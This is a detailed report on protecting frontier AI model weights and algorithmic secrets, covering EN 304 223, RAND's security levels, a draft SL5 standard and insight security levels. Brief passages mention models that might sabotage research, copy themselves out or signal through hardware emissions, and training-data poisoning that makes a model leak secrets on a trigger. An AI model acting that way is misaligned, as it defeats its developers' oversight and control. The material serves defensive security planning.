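EN 304 223 defines a developer as any business, organization or individual that creates or adapts an AI model or system, so every requirement marked "shall" has to make sense for all of them. Someone working alone could not follow a rule that two people must approve each copy of the weights, and a rule about shielding server rooms would be irrelevant to a shop that rents its chatbot from another company. The committee could have written separate tiers for organizations facing different threats. Because it wrote only one, it had to use words such as "proportionate" and "appropriate".

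ETSI's guide gives formal approval of threat models before deployment as an example, but exempts small organizations. It makes a similar exception for adopting a full supply chain framework. If recommended examples need exceptions, a compulsory requirement at that level of detail would have shut out many organizations.

The national bodies' vote seems to have changed little in the text. The guide quotes the April specification provision by provision, and most of that wording is close to the final standard. A few phrases changed. For example, developers now have to apply "controls" to their APIs, where before they had to apply "appropriate controls". The sentence on weights did not change, and it was already vague when the committee approved it in the spring. Voting might still push a text toward vagueness in other cases, because national bodies represent countries with different industries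 and laws, and people who disagree about what security should cost can all accept a sentence that leaves the cost open.

The breadth of the audience seems to be the better explanation. The same committee required disabled ports and secure startup in its platform specification, which it wrote for designers of computing platforms, who can all do those things. The comparison is imperfect because exact rules are easier to write for hardware than for staffing or budgets. Still, it suggests that a committee of this kind could write specific requirements for frontier developers if asked to write for them alone.

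General wording also has advantages. It does not go out of date each time attackers find a new method, and it allows a developer to go well beyond the minimum. Because "proportionate" has no upper limit, a government or large customer could decide that it requires a frontier developer to meet a particular level of protection set out in a more specific document, and refuse to accept anything less.

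## Security levels for model weights

A government could define "proportionate" protection for model weights by starting with RAND's five security levels. RAND published the levels in 2024 to give developers and officials common terms for how much security a model needs. It also sorts attackers into five numbered classes, and each security level is meant to stop the class with the same number.

### How RAND derived the levels

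The security levels are based on 38 ways of stealing weights that RAND's experts scored. RAND calls these attack vectors and groups them into nine categories, which range from running unauthorized code to bribing staff. It included most of the methods because it had found a documented case of someone using them successfully. For a few methods that only states use, RAND relied on several experts who said that such attacks had happened. It included some attacks specific to AI because most of the experts who commented thought they were likely to work.

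The scores run from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success, and each higher score raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The published scores approximate the central expert opinion and are not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

RAND put each defense against a particular method into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. For example, candidate placement, in which an intelligence service trains someone to win a job at the target company, scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. By this rule, defenses against it start at SL4. Bribery scored 4 for OC3, so defenses against it start at SL3. RAND then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds, partly because some measures depend on others.

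The cutoff is a little optimistic. A score of 1 could mean an attack has nearly a one in five chance of succeeding, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. However, the scores assume a target with roughly SL1 protection, and a company at SL3 should be harder to attack by most routes.

RAND's definitions all describe a system, and they differ in which operations the system stops and how confident RAND is that it would.

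| Level | Operations | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "amateur attempts" | "can likely thwart" |
| SL2 | "professional opportunistic efforts by attackers that execute moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks" | "can likely thwart most" |
| SL3 | "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | "can likely thwart" |
| SL4 | "standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | "can likely thwart most" |
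| SL5 | "top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

The claim for SL5 is much weaker than the others. An SL4 system will probably stop most of the operations it is designed to resist, while an SL5 system could only plausibly be claimed to do so. The experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Only six of the 32 people RAND interviewed were national security officials, compared with 14 from frontier AI companies. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

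For each level, RAND also wrote a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimated to be the minimum. RAND intended the benchmarks for calibration, not as a standard that an auditor could check. A developer could reach a level by other means, or adopt nearly everything on the list and still lose the weights through one forgotten, poorly protected copy.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good ordinary practice, such as prompt software updates, hardware keys for logging in and keeping weights off laptops. Each level includes everything below it. These are the main additions at the higher levels:

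| Area | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Physically separate setups; encryption during use where chips support it | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
| Outgoing data | A cap for researchers who run their own code near the weights, such as 1 percent of the weights' size a year | A hardware cap on all connections, such as 5 percent a year | No more than 50 gigabytes (GB) a month from the isolated network, by any route |
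| Staff | Background checks; two approvals for changes to sensitive code; at most 20 people able to copy weights | Closer monitoring of people with direct access; occasional integrity tests | Nobody works on the system alone; physical protection for executives and key staff |
| Buildings | Guarded or locked data centers; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | No phones or laptops near the weights | Armed guards; protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |
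| Suppliers | Security to match the developer's own | Source-code audits of hardware | Only in-house or extremely reliable sources |
| Independent security layers | Two | Four | Eight |

The central idea of SL3 is that even authorized staff should not be able to read the weight file. They can use functions that the security team has certified, such as sending the model text and getting text back. They can also run their own code on a server with a capped output, or work freely in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND points out that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals break this rule because they give full access to the weights, so even SL3 would change the way many researchers work. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which people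 familiar with security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3.

At SL4, the developer has to assume the attacker knows of many unpublished software flaws, so the most important limits move from software into hardware. One example is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of them with experience of state-level hacking, and can veto product decisions that would weaken security.

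A security layer counts as independent only if it would hold after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any one fails, the whole system fails the test. Several layers are required because a state may already have a way through some of them. The doubling in the number of layers, from two to four to eight, looks like a rule of thumb.

RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would slow research. Some insisted that weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about output caps, which some considered extremely useful and almost no burden, and others considered ineffective and very disruptive.

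### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025, is trying to make SL5, the top level, something a developer could build. Its participants include AI developers, chip providers, data center operators and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said the task force aimed to give US developers the option of deploying SL5 within three years.

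Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* a year after the group started. It aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with developers able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though being listed does not imply endorsement.

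The draft is written mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a company might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and could then keep the model off the internet. However, the draft describes no way to serve a protected model to the public. Each developer decides which of its models are "covered models" that need SL5 protection.

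The draft goes further than RAND's levels in what it aims to protect. Thiergart and colleagues cover the integrity and availability of models as well as their confidentiality, and include algorithmic secrets and training inputs among the assets. They also mention AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, but leave measures specific to that threat for later versions.

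The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of controls. The catalog sorts controls into 20 families, such as physical protection and personnel security. Many controls have blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, the "Heterogeneity" control requires diverse technologies for certain components, and the organization chooses which ones. The draft fills in that blank with the encryption devices on links between sites, and requires each link to have at least two of them from different suppliers. A company that already uses the catalog can therefore see what SL5 would add.

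Version 0.1 of the standard covers only measures that take years to prepare. The full version will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold classified information up to the secret level.

### The network and its enclaves

Under the draft, a developer trains and uses covered models on a network with no connection to any outside network. This stops an attacker from breaking in over the internet, and malware that gets in some other way cannot simply send files back to the attacker. The network can still use encrypted lines to link several sites, including offices far from the data center.

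Data on each of those lines passes through two encryptors in a row, each from a different supplier. An intelligence service that has found a flaw in one device, or persuaded its supplier to plant one, still has to defeat the other. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". It helps less if both suppliers use the same faulty component, since a single flaw could then defeat both devices.

The network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for covered models and the systems that need direct access to their weights. Training and inference both happen in an enclave. Most researchers and experiments stay outside and communicate with the model through a narrow connection, so an intruder who takes over a researcher's computer would still be outside the enclave.

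Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature can run in an enclave. The signature lets the machine check that nobody has altered the code since it was approved. Researchers cannot type commands and run them there immediately, as they often do now. These restrictions are meant to stop malware and employees who write a short program to copy the weights. When a covered model writes code for its own experiments, that code runs outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges.

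Signing may not stop an attacker from combining approved operations, each harmless on its own, into a sequence that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's built-in software check the sequence, or merging operations into larger blocks that someone has verified as a whole. They are not sure that either would work for all the tasks a developer needs.

### Protection inside the chips

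AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models, sit in ordinary host computers that send them work. Normally an attacker who controls the host has a good chance of reaching the data on the accelerator. Under the draft, the accelerator controls who can read its memory, and not even the host's administrator can override it. Data arrives encrypted, and the accelerator encrypts any data it sends out.

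Large models run on many accelerators at once, so the draft also calls for encrypting the data that travels between them, in case someone taps a cable. The chips have to prove their identity and the state of their software to each other before they exchange data, a process called attestation. Weights must be readable during computation, so the chips need protection against someone opening them up. The response to tampering could include erasing the data.

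Current chips do not do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's main processor, and commercial products do not address physical attacks. The draft also has developers test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, partly to confirm that the isolation works. Tampering at the factory is harder to deal with, because someone who alters the chip's design could bypass every other protection on it.

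### Buildings and staff

ICD 705 is a 2010 US intelligence directive on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where agencies handle their most sensitive information. The directive and its technical standards cover construction, alarms, access, soundproofing and TEMPEST, the government's term for protection against spying on the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off.

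The draft adapts part of ICD 705 for areas it calls red zones, which contain all the network's hardware and every place where people can access it. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. There are no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can follow them in. In the weight enclaves, the racks for covered models have their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. One reason for the extra layer is that an advanced AI model might learn to send messages through its hardware's emissions.

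A government agency normally has to accredit a SCIF, but in the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does it. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether this gives meaningful assurance.

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for the people in charge of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. The company also interviews staff at the top two levels and their references. From SenL-3 upward, employees report contacts with foreigners. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. These checks are meant to catch planted candidates and employees who have become vulnerable to bribery or blackmail.

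Vetting will miss some people, so the draft also requires two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, to approve sensitive operations on weights or their encryption keys. The company can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. A spy service would then have to recruit both people, or recruit one and trick the other into approving.

At least two authorized people must be present in a red zone at all times, and only SenL-5 staff can enter without an escort. Read literally, these rules also cover researchers' offices, since anywhere a person can access the network must be in a red zone. A developer would have to put hundreds of researchers through its strictest vetting or have them escorted all day. That seems hard to reconcile with reserving SenL-5 for a small group of custodians, and later versions will probably have to relax the rules.

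### What has to start early

A developer can add many security measures in a few weeks, but a shielded building takes much longer. Thiergart and colleagues list facility construction, hardware and the ability to vet staff among the items that need years of notice. Chips may be the hardest of these, because chipmakers have to include security features before they finish a design. A developer that asks for better isolation after a chip goes on sale has to wait for a later chip.

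According to MATS, an AI safety research program, the task force is now building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers and is still aiming for 2028. A mock facility can show whether researchers can work under these rules, but not how well it would withstand a real OC5 operation.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a leading intelligence service, because the company can use only legally available sources. Closer cooperation with the government might help, perhaps through classified contracts or new legislation. They also have not settled how to screen foreign citizens, or how far privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want.

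Training data is another unsolved problem. Even if an isolated network keeps the weights from getting out, the developer still has to bring in text and code from outside, which an attacker may have poisoned. Under the draft, this material stays in a separate staging area until automated tools have checked it, and people review what the tools flag. But according to the draft, the best available defenses are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries".

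### How long a thief would need

Suppose an attacker has defeated everything else and can send data out of an enclave unnoticed. The draft's last defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The time needed to copy a file is

t = S/B

where S is the size of the file and B is the bandwidth, the amount of data the line can carry per second. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At one gigabit per second (Gbit/s), a common speed for an office network, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At one megabit per second (Mbit/s) it takes about 185 days.

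The thief may not need the whole file, though. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per parameter, which would shrink this one to 500 GB. Many models are also divided into parts called experts, only some of which process any given piece of text, and a quarter of the weights might be enough for some dangerous uses. RAND therefore advises developers to set the limit as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size.

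| Bandwidth | Full file (2 terabytes) | At 4 bits per parameter (500 GB) | A quarter of that (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 25 kbit/s | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

The last row, at 25 kilobits per second (kbit/s), corresponds to RAND's SL4 example of 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At that speed, the thief would get a rather old model even in the best case. A limit of 1 Mbit/s, which looked like half a year of protection, might give less than two weeks.

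RAND's SL5 allowance of 50 GB a month is looser than the SL4 cap for a model of this size. It adds up to 600 GB a year, or 30 percent of the file, and the 125 GB version could be transferred out in two and a half months. But the SL4 cap would still apply to network connections, and several people have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

Running more copies of a model can shorten the time needed to steal it. If a developer runs the same model in ten enclaves, each with its own 1 Mbit/s line, an attacker who controls all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and have all of it in 18.5 days. The developer would therefore need to set one limit on the combined data rate of all copies.

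The formula also applies only to data that leaves over a network. Someone who walks out with a full 2-terabyte drive after an hour has moved data at an average of 4.4 Gbit/s. A bandwidth limit therefore offers little protection without searches, disabled ports and rules about who can be alone with the machines.

The developer's own traffic has to fit through the same line. At about six bytes per English word, 1 Mbit/s carries roughly 20,000 words a second, which is plenty for a team of people. At 25 kbit/s it is about 500 words a second, and a company with thousands of AI agents doing research could easily need more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or moving programs that need a lot of output into the enclave. They have not yet recommended a specific limit. A thief can also hide stolen data in ordinary answers,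 but the total still cannot exceed the cap.

Sometimes a developer needs to move the whole model, for example to a new data center. Under the draft, anything too large for the line travels on encrypted physical media, so a complete copy leaves the enclave in one trip. That copy's security depends on the encryption key, the courier and the people who approve the transfer, and an intelligence service might well target those instead.

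The limit does very little to protect algorithmic secrets, since a page of notes takes a fraction of a second to send even at 25 kbit/s.

### The cost to training across several sites

Some developers may want to train one model in several data centers at once, for instance because no single site has enough power. The sites then have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections that training calculates for each parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full set of gradients takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Sending one set at 1 Mbit/s would take 185 days, and conventional training needs a new set after every step.

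The draft requires each weight enclave to fit in a single facility and does not allow direct network connections between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across sites infeasible. One idea, which they call speculative, is to do reinforcement learning at separate sites and carry the gradients between them on physical media once a day. A daily delivery of 2 terabytes averages about 185 Mbit/s, much faster than the capped connection, but each site would have to train for a day at a time without the others' gradients. Compression could help somewhat, but even if a developer shrank its gradients a hundredfold, each exchange would take almost two days at 1 Mbit/s.

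A faster direct link would solve this, but only if nobody could intercept the traffic or use the link to break in. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even several approved encryptors in a row would be enough to stop the most capable states, and have asked for evidence either way. Until that is known, a developer planning for SL5 has a strong reason to put all the hardware for a training run at one site, which it has to choose years before the run begins.

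## Protecting algorithmic secrets

Limits on outgoing data barely slow the theft of algorithmic secrets. A 10-kilobyte (KB) note, about 1,700 words, takes 0.08 seconds to send over a 1 Mbit/s line and about three seconds over a 25 kbit/s line. A thief who has understood the note may not need to send it at all, because they can remember what it says.

In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart remarked that theft of algorithmic secrets had received less attention than theft of weights. A month earlier, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, had proposed a separate security scale for secrets. To reach a given level, a developer needs a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from taking more than 1 KB of the most useful 10 KB of information from the past month. Nobody could measure that precisely, but it gives an idea of how little has to leak. Dean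 estimates that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but the ratio between the figures given, 1 KB and 2 terabytes, is two billion.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a much more detailed framework in July 2026. It has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same attacker classes as the weight security levels. Each level includes the measures from the weight security level with the same number and adds further measures.

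### What counts as an algorithmic secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both an idea and its working implementation as an algorithmic insight, and sort insights into three categories:

- Training insights improve a model before or during its main training run. They include tricks that keep training stable and scaling laws, which predict how much better a model gets with more data and computing power.
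- Post-training insights improve a model after that run, usually at low cost. One example is a way to adapt a model by training only a small number of added parameters.
- Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it.

The detailed examples all come from published work, so they show what a secret might look like rather than which secrets matter now. The gains from such methods are large. According to cited research, the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold saving each year.

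How hard a secret is to keep depends on its size, the number of people who need access, the medium that holds it, and how much outsiders can observe. How much a thief would want it depends partly on whether it works on other models and how long it stays valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to defend. They also decided against a separate list of controls for each type of secret, because the same secret often exists in several forms and a thief needs only the least protected one.

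### How a thief could get them

The framework relies heavily on expert judgment. Twenty specialists took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in person in San Francisco and ten by worksheet. They judged which attacker classes could use each method of theft and how well defenses would work. The researchers also held eight interviews, searched the literature and asked for comments on a draft.

Twenty people is a small sample, and most of them were security specialists. Only one is listed as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much a given rule would slow research. The experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined into scores from 1 to 5. A high score may therefore mean that most experts thought an attack feasible, not that it would usually succeed. The full scores are not in the appendix cited for them,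 which makes close calls hard to check.

The final list has 44 methods of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took 38 from RAND's work on weights and added six that are specific to secrets:

- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets when it meets a trigger
- getting information from former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation
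- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person

Five of the six depend on what people know, say or leave in view. A recorder behind a conference-room television, like the one OpenAI found in 2026, could capture an explanation of how to train a model, though not the model's weights. In a 2016 shoulder-surfing experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and saw sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

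Some methods were feasible even for a lone amateur, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff and approaching former employees. These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes, so ordinary good practice would stop many of them.

The workshop's main worry was human intelligence, the use of people as sources. This fits the wider pattern of Chinese economic espionage against the United States, in which Tromblay (2025) called insiders "the most damaging vector". AI researchers may be unusually easy to approach, because their field values open discussion, they meet outsiders at conferences, and they may not realize that a technical detail is secret. Elicitation, or drawing out secrets through conversation, is also hard to detect. A researcher who falls for it has no disloyal intentions that a background check could find, and the conversation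 leaves nothing in the company's logs.

Former employees can also take secrets with them. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) describes recent lawsuits in which AI companies accused departing staff of taking secrets in their last days and going straight to a competitor. A company can search for copied files, but an engineer who copies nothing still remembers how the models work. A confidentiality agreement lets the company sue, but this is presumably little help if the former employee has moved abroad to work for a foreign government.

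### What compartmentalization adds at each level

A developer can't lock up knowledge that hundreds of people use, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their levels on compartmentalization, which means giving each person and system only the information their work requires. This limits how much one thief can get, though it does not prevent every theft.

They illustrate this with a researcher at an imaginary company who chooses training data and needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different data mixtures.

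| Level | What separates the teams' secrets | How the researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Nothing beyond the company login | Opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with people who need it | Asks a manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Codenamed compartments, with access lists enforced by software | Receives a summary without the techniques, through a channel that logs the transfer and raises an alert |
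| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Receives the summary after two people approve it, with a hidden mark that identifies the recipient |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Asks through administrators who cannot see technical content; the summary arrives on a storage device under a two-person rule |

ISL1 adds only a few measures to those for protecting weights, such as keeping internal test models off the public internet. ISL2 has more, but most are cheap. One measure specific to AI companies is to restrict the training of public models on secret documents, because the models might reveal what they learned. At this level, a stolen password exposes one team's work instead of everyone's, provided managers actually limit what they share.

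Security measures start to hinder daily research at ISL3. Staff cannot use their own devices for AI research or plug in USB drives. Software restricts copying and screen captures, and monitors for unusual behavior. Researchers can no longer browse another team's work for something useful.

Tighter compartmentalization at OpenAI made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, according to a Financial Times report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025). "You either had everything or nothing," one person said, though the company later became better at giving people only the information they needed. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that these problems should lessen as a company learns where to draw the boundaries.

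ISL4 affects employees' private lives as well as their work. Staff need approval for some foreign travel, those with access to the most sensitive secrets report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and the company reviews papers and posts that might touch on its secrets. People can work remotely only from a few approved locations, and guards may search bags at the exit. The company also sets canary traps, in which different people get slightly different versions of a recipe, so that a leaked copy identifies its source. (The changes have to be small enough that honest researchers don't waste a training run on them.)

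Developers at ISL4 also stop using outside AI coding assistants for sensitive work. A frontier developer can use its own models instead, as long as it restricts each copy of the assistant to information its user is allowed to see.

At ISL5, people with access to the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them. They cannot work from home and may have to live on site. Only people cleared by a single country's government can access certain secrets, which would seriously restrict companies that recruit worldwide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that ISL5 is particularly awkward for AI research because good ideas often come from combining work in several areas. Even with these restrictions, their claim for ISL5 is as cautious as RAND's for SL5.

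The experts disagreed about the upper security levels. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. The experts largely agreed that protecting the secrets would require measures that slow research, and on how much those measures would slow it, but disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the delay.

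### How far smaller groups help

Dean assumes that about 0.5 percent of people with broad access to a leading American developer's secrets are leaking them to a foreign state, roughly the rate among important staff on the Manhattan Project. If that applies to each person independently, the chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one spy is

p = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

For 1,000 people, p is over 99 percent. For 100 people it is 39 percent, and for 20 people about 10 percent.

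Suppose a developer divides 1,000 people into ten compartments of 100. It would still have five spies on average, but each could see only a tenth of the secrets. About four of the ten compartments would contain a spy on average, so the state would get about 40% of the secrets and would need more recruits to get the rest. Much smaller compartments would help more, but would also make research harder.

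The 0.5 percent figure is a guess. The spies would also not really be independent, because a state would try to recruit people in the compartments where it had none. Dean expects automation to help, because AI would do more of the research and the number of people with access to recent secrets would fall to 100 or 200. Fewer people would then know each secret, but the AI systems that replaced the others would also need access to it.

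### Three different secrets

The framework is least helpful for a short idea, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models. Encryption and hidden marks on files don't protect it once someone has learned it. The only strong protection is to limit how many people know it, which is possible while a small team is still testing it. If the idea works, the company will want to use it in every model, so many more engineers will have to learn it and the secret will become harder to keep.

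A large training pipeline, the software that takes a model from raw data to finished weights, is easier to protect than a short idea. It may have tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorize, and different teams can hold different parts. The file is still small: 50,000 lines of 40 characters each take up 2 megabytes and cross a 1 Mbit/s line in 16 seconds. But a thief has to copy it, which gives monitoring software a chance to detect the theft. The ISL3 measures against copying should therefore do much more for a pipeline than for an idea.

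Releasing a product can reveal some of the secrets behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, as a concept that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. After release, a developer can no longer keep the concept secret, but it can still protect the details of the training method, which may save a competitor months of experiments. If the developer uses the model only internally, it can keep the concept secret for longer.

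### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Some algorithmic secrets lose their value quickly, which weakens the case for guarding any particular method more than the case for guarding the laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that some secrets give an advantage for only weeks, because a better method replaces them or a rival discovers the same thing, while others could stay valuable for years. They suggest that developers consider this when deciding what to protect. Spending years building a secure facility for one short-lived secret would make no sense, but the facility would protect every later secret too, and a spy who stayed in place could deliver each new one as it appeared.

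Another objection is that sharing methods speeds up useful science. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't try to refute this, but they write that a technique for better medical reasoning differs greatly from one that makes it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, and that people strongly disagree about whether spreading general improvements is good for society. They suggest that post-training and inference methods may need particular attention because a small group could use them to make a freely available model more capable without paying for a full training run.

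Using a stolen method requires chips, data and engineers, which a criminal gang would probably lack. A state with its own AI companies could apply the method to every model they build. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model.

A shortage of chips limits even a state, but better methods let it do more with the chips it has. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year, but that at any point, more chips still produce a better model. If so, a thief with fewer chips would remain behind the leader but would close some of the gap. At the same event, he said that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage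 Threats*. He was asking for government help in protecting AI companies, so the figure is probably best treated as rough.

Good methods reduced the number of chips DeepSeek needed, but it still needed a great many. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's models competed with leading American models on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power. But the company's well-known figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

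The framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describes what it would probably take to protect a given secret from a given class of attacker. They deliberately leave the developer to decide which secrets deserve protection. A company that thinks its weights are more likely to be targeted than its methods could reasonably choose SL4 for the weights and only ISL2 for the methods. A government that wanted to require a higher level would have to decide which methods to cover without knowing what most of them were.

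## Whether a baseline helps against a state

Before requiring frontier developers to do more than a baseline standard asks, a government would need to know how much protection the baseline already gives. The case against relying on one runs as follows:

1. Committees write baseline standards for ordinary organizations facing common attackers.
2. State-level operations use methods that these standards do not address.
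3. An attacker needs only one open route.
4. So a developer that complies with a baseline standard gets little protection from a state.

Each premise is at least partly true, but the conclusion goes further than they do.

### Testing the premises

NIST's baselines clearly fit the first premise, because NIST lists insiders and advanced persistent threats among the conditions they do not address. That EN 304 223 also fits is an inference. ETSI calls its requirements a baseline, names no attackers, and lets operators weigh controls against cost and their own tolerance for risk. The text neither excludes foreign intelligence services nor suggests that the committee had them in mind.

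The second premise needs narrowing. In the expert scores in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, nine of the 38 methods get the lowest score for every class below state level and a higher score for at least one of the two state classes. (RAND's own text counts eight.) The nine are:

- planting a backdoor in a security product or protocol
- working out a model's parameters from its answers
- reading secrets from electromagnetic or other emissions
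- getting past the locks and guards of a building
- breaking into protected hardware
- an armed break-in
- a military takeover
- placing a candidate in a job at the company
- using leverage over the company as a whole

EN 304 223 has provisions that are relevant to perhaps two of these. Its limits on API queries make it harder to work out a model's parameters, and its supply chain checks might catch a backdoor.

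However, a state does not have to use any of the nine methods. RAND gave nine others its top score for a standard state operation (OC4), which means a better than 80 percent chance of success. They include tricking staff, using exposed passwords, finding a poorly protected copy of the weights and tampering with outside code that the company uses. By the same scores, even a lone professional (OC2) has at least a 20 percent chance with each. The methods that work best for states are therefore ones that other attackers use too.

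The third premise is true of complete routes but not of single weaknesses. RAND (2024) counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker was still far from obtaining them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a real campaign typically chains several methods. The defender has to break at least one step of every route, because the attacker needs to complete only one route.

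Suppose a state tries to steal the weights both over the network, with a 50 percent chance of success, and through a recruited employee, with a 30 percent chance. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.3) = 65%

If baseline measures cut the network route to 10 percent and do nothing about recruitment, the total falls to 37 percent. The numbers are invented, but a reduction of that size would be well worth having. Even perfect network security, though, could not bring the total below 30 percent. The benefit also shrinks with repeated attempts. Over five such operations, the chance of at least one success falls only from 99.5 to 90 percent. A frontier developer probably faces repeated attempts, so it would gain much less from the baseline than a company that a state tries to rob only once.

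Other industries also provide some evidence. RAND cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. RAND infers that the security requirements and resources in those sectors are not enough to consistently keep foreign states out.

A baseline can "help" in three senses. Its measures are sufficient if they would stop most state-level operations on their own, useful if they make those operations less likely to succeed or more expensive, and necessary if no developer could be secure without them. The argument gives good reason to think a baseline is not sufficient, but it leaves open whether the measures are useful or necessary.

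### The requirements side by side

The table compares EN 304 223 with security levels SL3 and SL5. The SL3 column comes from RAND, and the SL5 column combines RAND's benchmark with the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The row on conversation uses the matching insight security levels because the levels for weights barely cover it. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

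| Subject | EN 304 223 | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound data | Controls on customers' API access; no limit on data leaving the network | Restricted interfaces to the weights; automatic detection of unusual activity | No outside connection; a hardware limit on data leaving the weight enclaves |
| Staff vetting | None; security training only | Background checks and an insider threat program | Five sensitivity levels, with interviews for the top two and regular rescreening |
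| Hardware | No specific requirement | Dedicated machines for weights; careful choice of hardware suppliers | Chips that shut out the host computer, prove their identity and resist tampering |
| Physical site | None | Guarded or locked data centers; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | Shielded rooms with interlocking doors; response to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes |
| Insider approval | Only the permissions each person needs | More than one person's approval for sensitive operations | Two people for weight operations, one of them from the most heavily vetted group |
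| Supply chain | Secure software processes; risk assessments; recorded reasons for exceptions | Suppliers as secure as the developer | In-house or extremely reliable sources; the same duties for subcontractors |
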